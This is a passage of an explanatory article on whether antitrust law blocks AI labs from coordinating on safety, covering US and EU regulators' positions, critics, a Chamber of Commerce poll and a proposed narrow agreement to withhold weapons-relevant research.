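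Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to build barriers against competitors. The companies asked for much more than permission to talk. A waiver for conversations alone would let labs compare their worries about a dangerous method, but might not protect them if they then agreed to withhold it.

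The Justice Department sounded more open. Its antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, said in April that he would consider "creative solutions" as long as they protected the department's core antitrust work, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. He was responding to companies that cited national security and competition with China in their deals, so he was not offering to approve a slowdown. In September a senior US official said enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether such collaborations were a problem. A lab could take that as an invitation to submit a specific plan.

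### Europe's position

Teresa Ribera, the European Union's competition chief, spoke at about the same time, and Law360 headlined its report *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Her view is nearly the opposite of the argument that competition causes a race to the bottom. Competition might reduce risk if customers can leave a careless developer, but it gives much less protection to people who never bought the model that harms them. Earlier that week, Ribera had said the EU must keep its rules for AI and large technology companies even if they caused conflict with other countries, according to RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026).

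Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, was more receptive to the labs. She promised to bring them together to discuss how public authorities could help them pace development, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*. Her promise did not include an antitrust exemption.

The European Commission could not easily grant labs an exemption. Constantin points out that the EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability. Companies must now judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions in EU law. The Commission can still send an informal guidance letter on novel questions, but the letter does not bind national courts. Labs with European customers would still face some legal risk even if Congress protected them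 completely in the United States.

### Critics and the Chamber poll

Hanley and Rao reject the exemption, but their October article sets out how to structure AI safety talks until "real leadership" arrives in Washington. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also argues that labs can do more joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Miller practises at V&E, a large law firm, so critics of big companies are not the only people arguing for using existing law.

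The law professor Zephyr Teachout objects to any special legal treatment for AI companies. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that labs do not need to collude to share safety information. The threat of lawsuits over harm makes investors reluctant to fund dangerous products, and she thinks collusion would weaken that threat. An antitrust exemption would not by itself stop accident victims from suing a lab. But labs that had all agreed to take the same precautions could point to one another in court as evidence that they had been reasonably careful, and none would face pressure from a safer competitor.

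In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether companies that slowed or coordinated the release of new AI capabilities for safety reasons needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption, but the most common answer was that agency guidance would still be useful. Some wanted prompt business review letters. One thought technology might soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies could amend or withdraw guidance more easily. At least one would accept either an exemption or guidance.

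The Chamber gave no head count, so the poll is a set of informed opinions and doesn't measure views across the profession. The question was also about an exemption for delaying products. An expert who opposed that might see less need for an exemption, or less harm in one, if labs only wanted to withhold a recipe for a toxin.

### Real obstacle or excuse?

People who want clearer rules argue that legal uncertainty deters labs from cooperating even when they would win in court. Anthropic has said that clarity about antitrust law would help determine whether and how labs can work together on safety standards. The agencies once acknowledged that fear of antitrust law could discourage useful collaborations. One of the Chamber's experts conceded the same point while opposing an exemption.

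The labs' behaviour gives mixed evidence on whether they need legal protection to coordinate. Legal caution probably accounts for some of the year that the Frontier Model Forum's members spent preparing their sharing agreement. It may also have kept OpenAI and Anthropic from testing each other's unreleased models, as Felstead suspects, but any company might hesitate to show a rival an unreleased product. The same companies have shared warnings, tested models and pooled information about distillation without an exemption.

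Labs have also failed to cooperate for reasons that have little to do with the law. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all labs to pause training for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to each lab's doubt that the others would follow. Antitrust law may have discouraged a joint promise, but any lab could have lawfully paused alone.

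A lab that wanted a narrow agreement could test the law by requesting a business review letter. No frontier lab appears to have announced such a request. A lab might reasonably decline to make one, because the request would reveal its plans and the letter would not stop private plaintiffs from suing. But companies that have lobbied Congress and regulators for an exemption have already accepted some publicity and delay.

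Legal uncertainty probably discourages some useful work, especially tests of unreleased models, and it is a serious obstacle to an agreed pause. It is a less convincing explanation for why labs have no agreement on dangerous research. Each lab can withhold that research on its own without legal trouble, and labs have not publicly proposed even a narrow agreement for the agencies to consider.

### An agreement that might win approval

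Labs would have the best chance of approval if their agreement were narrow. It might cover only methods that substantially help someone make biological or chemical weapons, and attacks on critical infrastructure that nobody can yet defend against. It would expressly let members develop, improve and sell their models as quickly as they liked. It would not cover general training methods, safety findings, or test results that customers need to compare products.

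Each lab would sign a separate contract with an independent reviewer, and the labs would not discuss individual papers with each other. Suppose a lab discovers that one kind of training data makes its model much better at designing toxins. It sends a paper on this to the reviewer, who has 14 days to decide whether the paper falls within the agreed categories. If it does, the lab withholds it for six months, and the reviewer tells the other labs to test their models for the same ability without revealing the method. If the reviewer does not answer in time, the lab may publish.

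Start-ups and universities could join on the same terms as the largest labs. This would answer the main objection in *Associated Press*, where members kept valuable news from competitors. Open membership would not make secrets harder to keep, as it usually does, because a new member would promise to withhold its own dangerous results without learning anyone else's.

A restriction would end early if someone else published the method. Otherwise it would end after six months, and the reviewer could extend it only by finding each time that the danger remained. The agreement itself would expire after three years. Every year the reviewer would publish the number of papers submitted, withheld and released, and the average delay. These figures would have to be fairly general, because rivals could learn where to look from a detailed list, as Georgy Flerov did in 1942 from the absence of fission papers.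 Once a restriction ended, the lab would normally publish the paper, and outsiders could judge whether the work had been dangerous.

The labs could submit this plan to the Justice Department before signing anything. If they still feared private lawsuits, they could ask the government to sponsor it under the Defense Production Act, though an administration that accuses them of trying to shut out competitors might refuse. They might also ask the European Commission for a guidance letter.

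Such an agreement would cover only a few papers a year, and a company that declined to join could still publish the same methods. Labs could widen it to cover training methods in general, but the agencies would then have much more reason to object.
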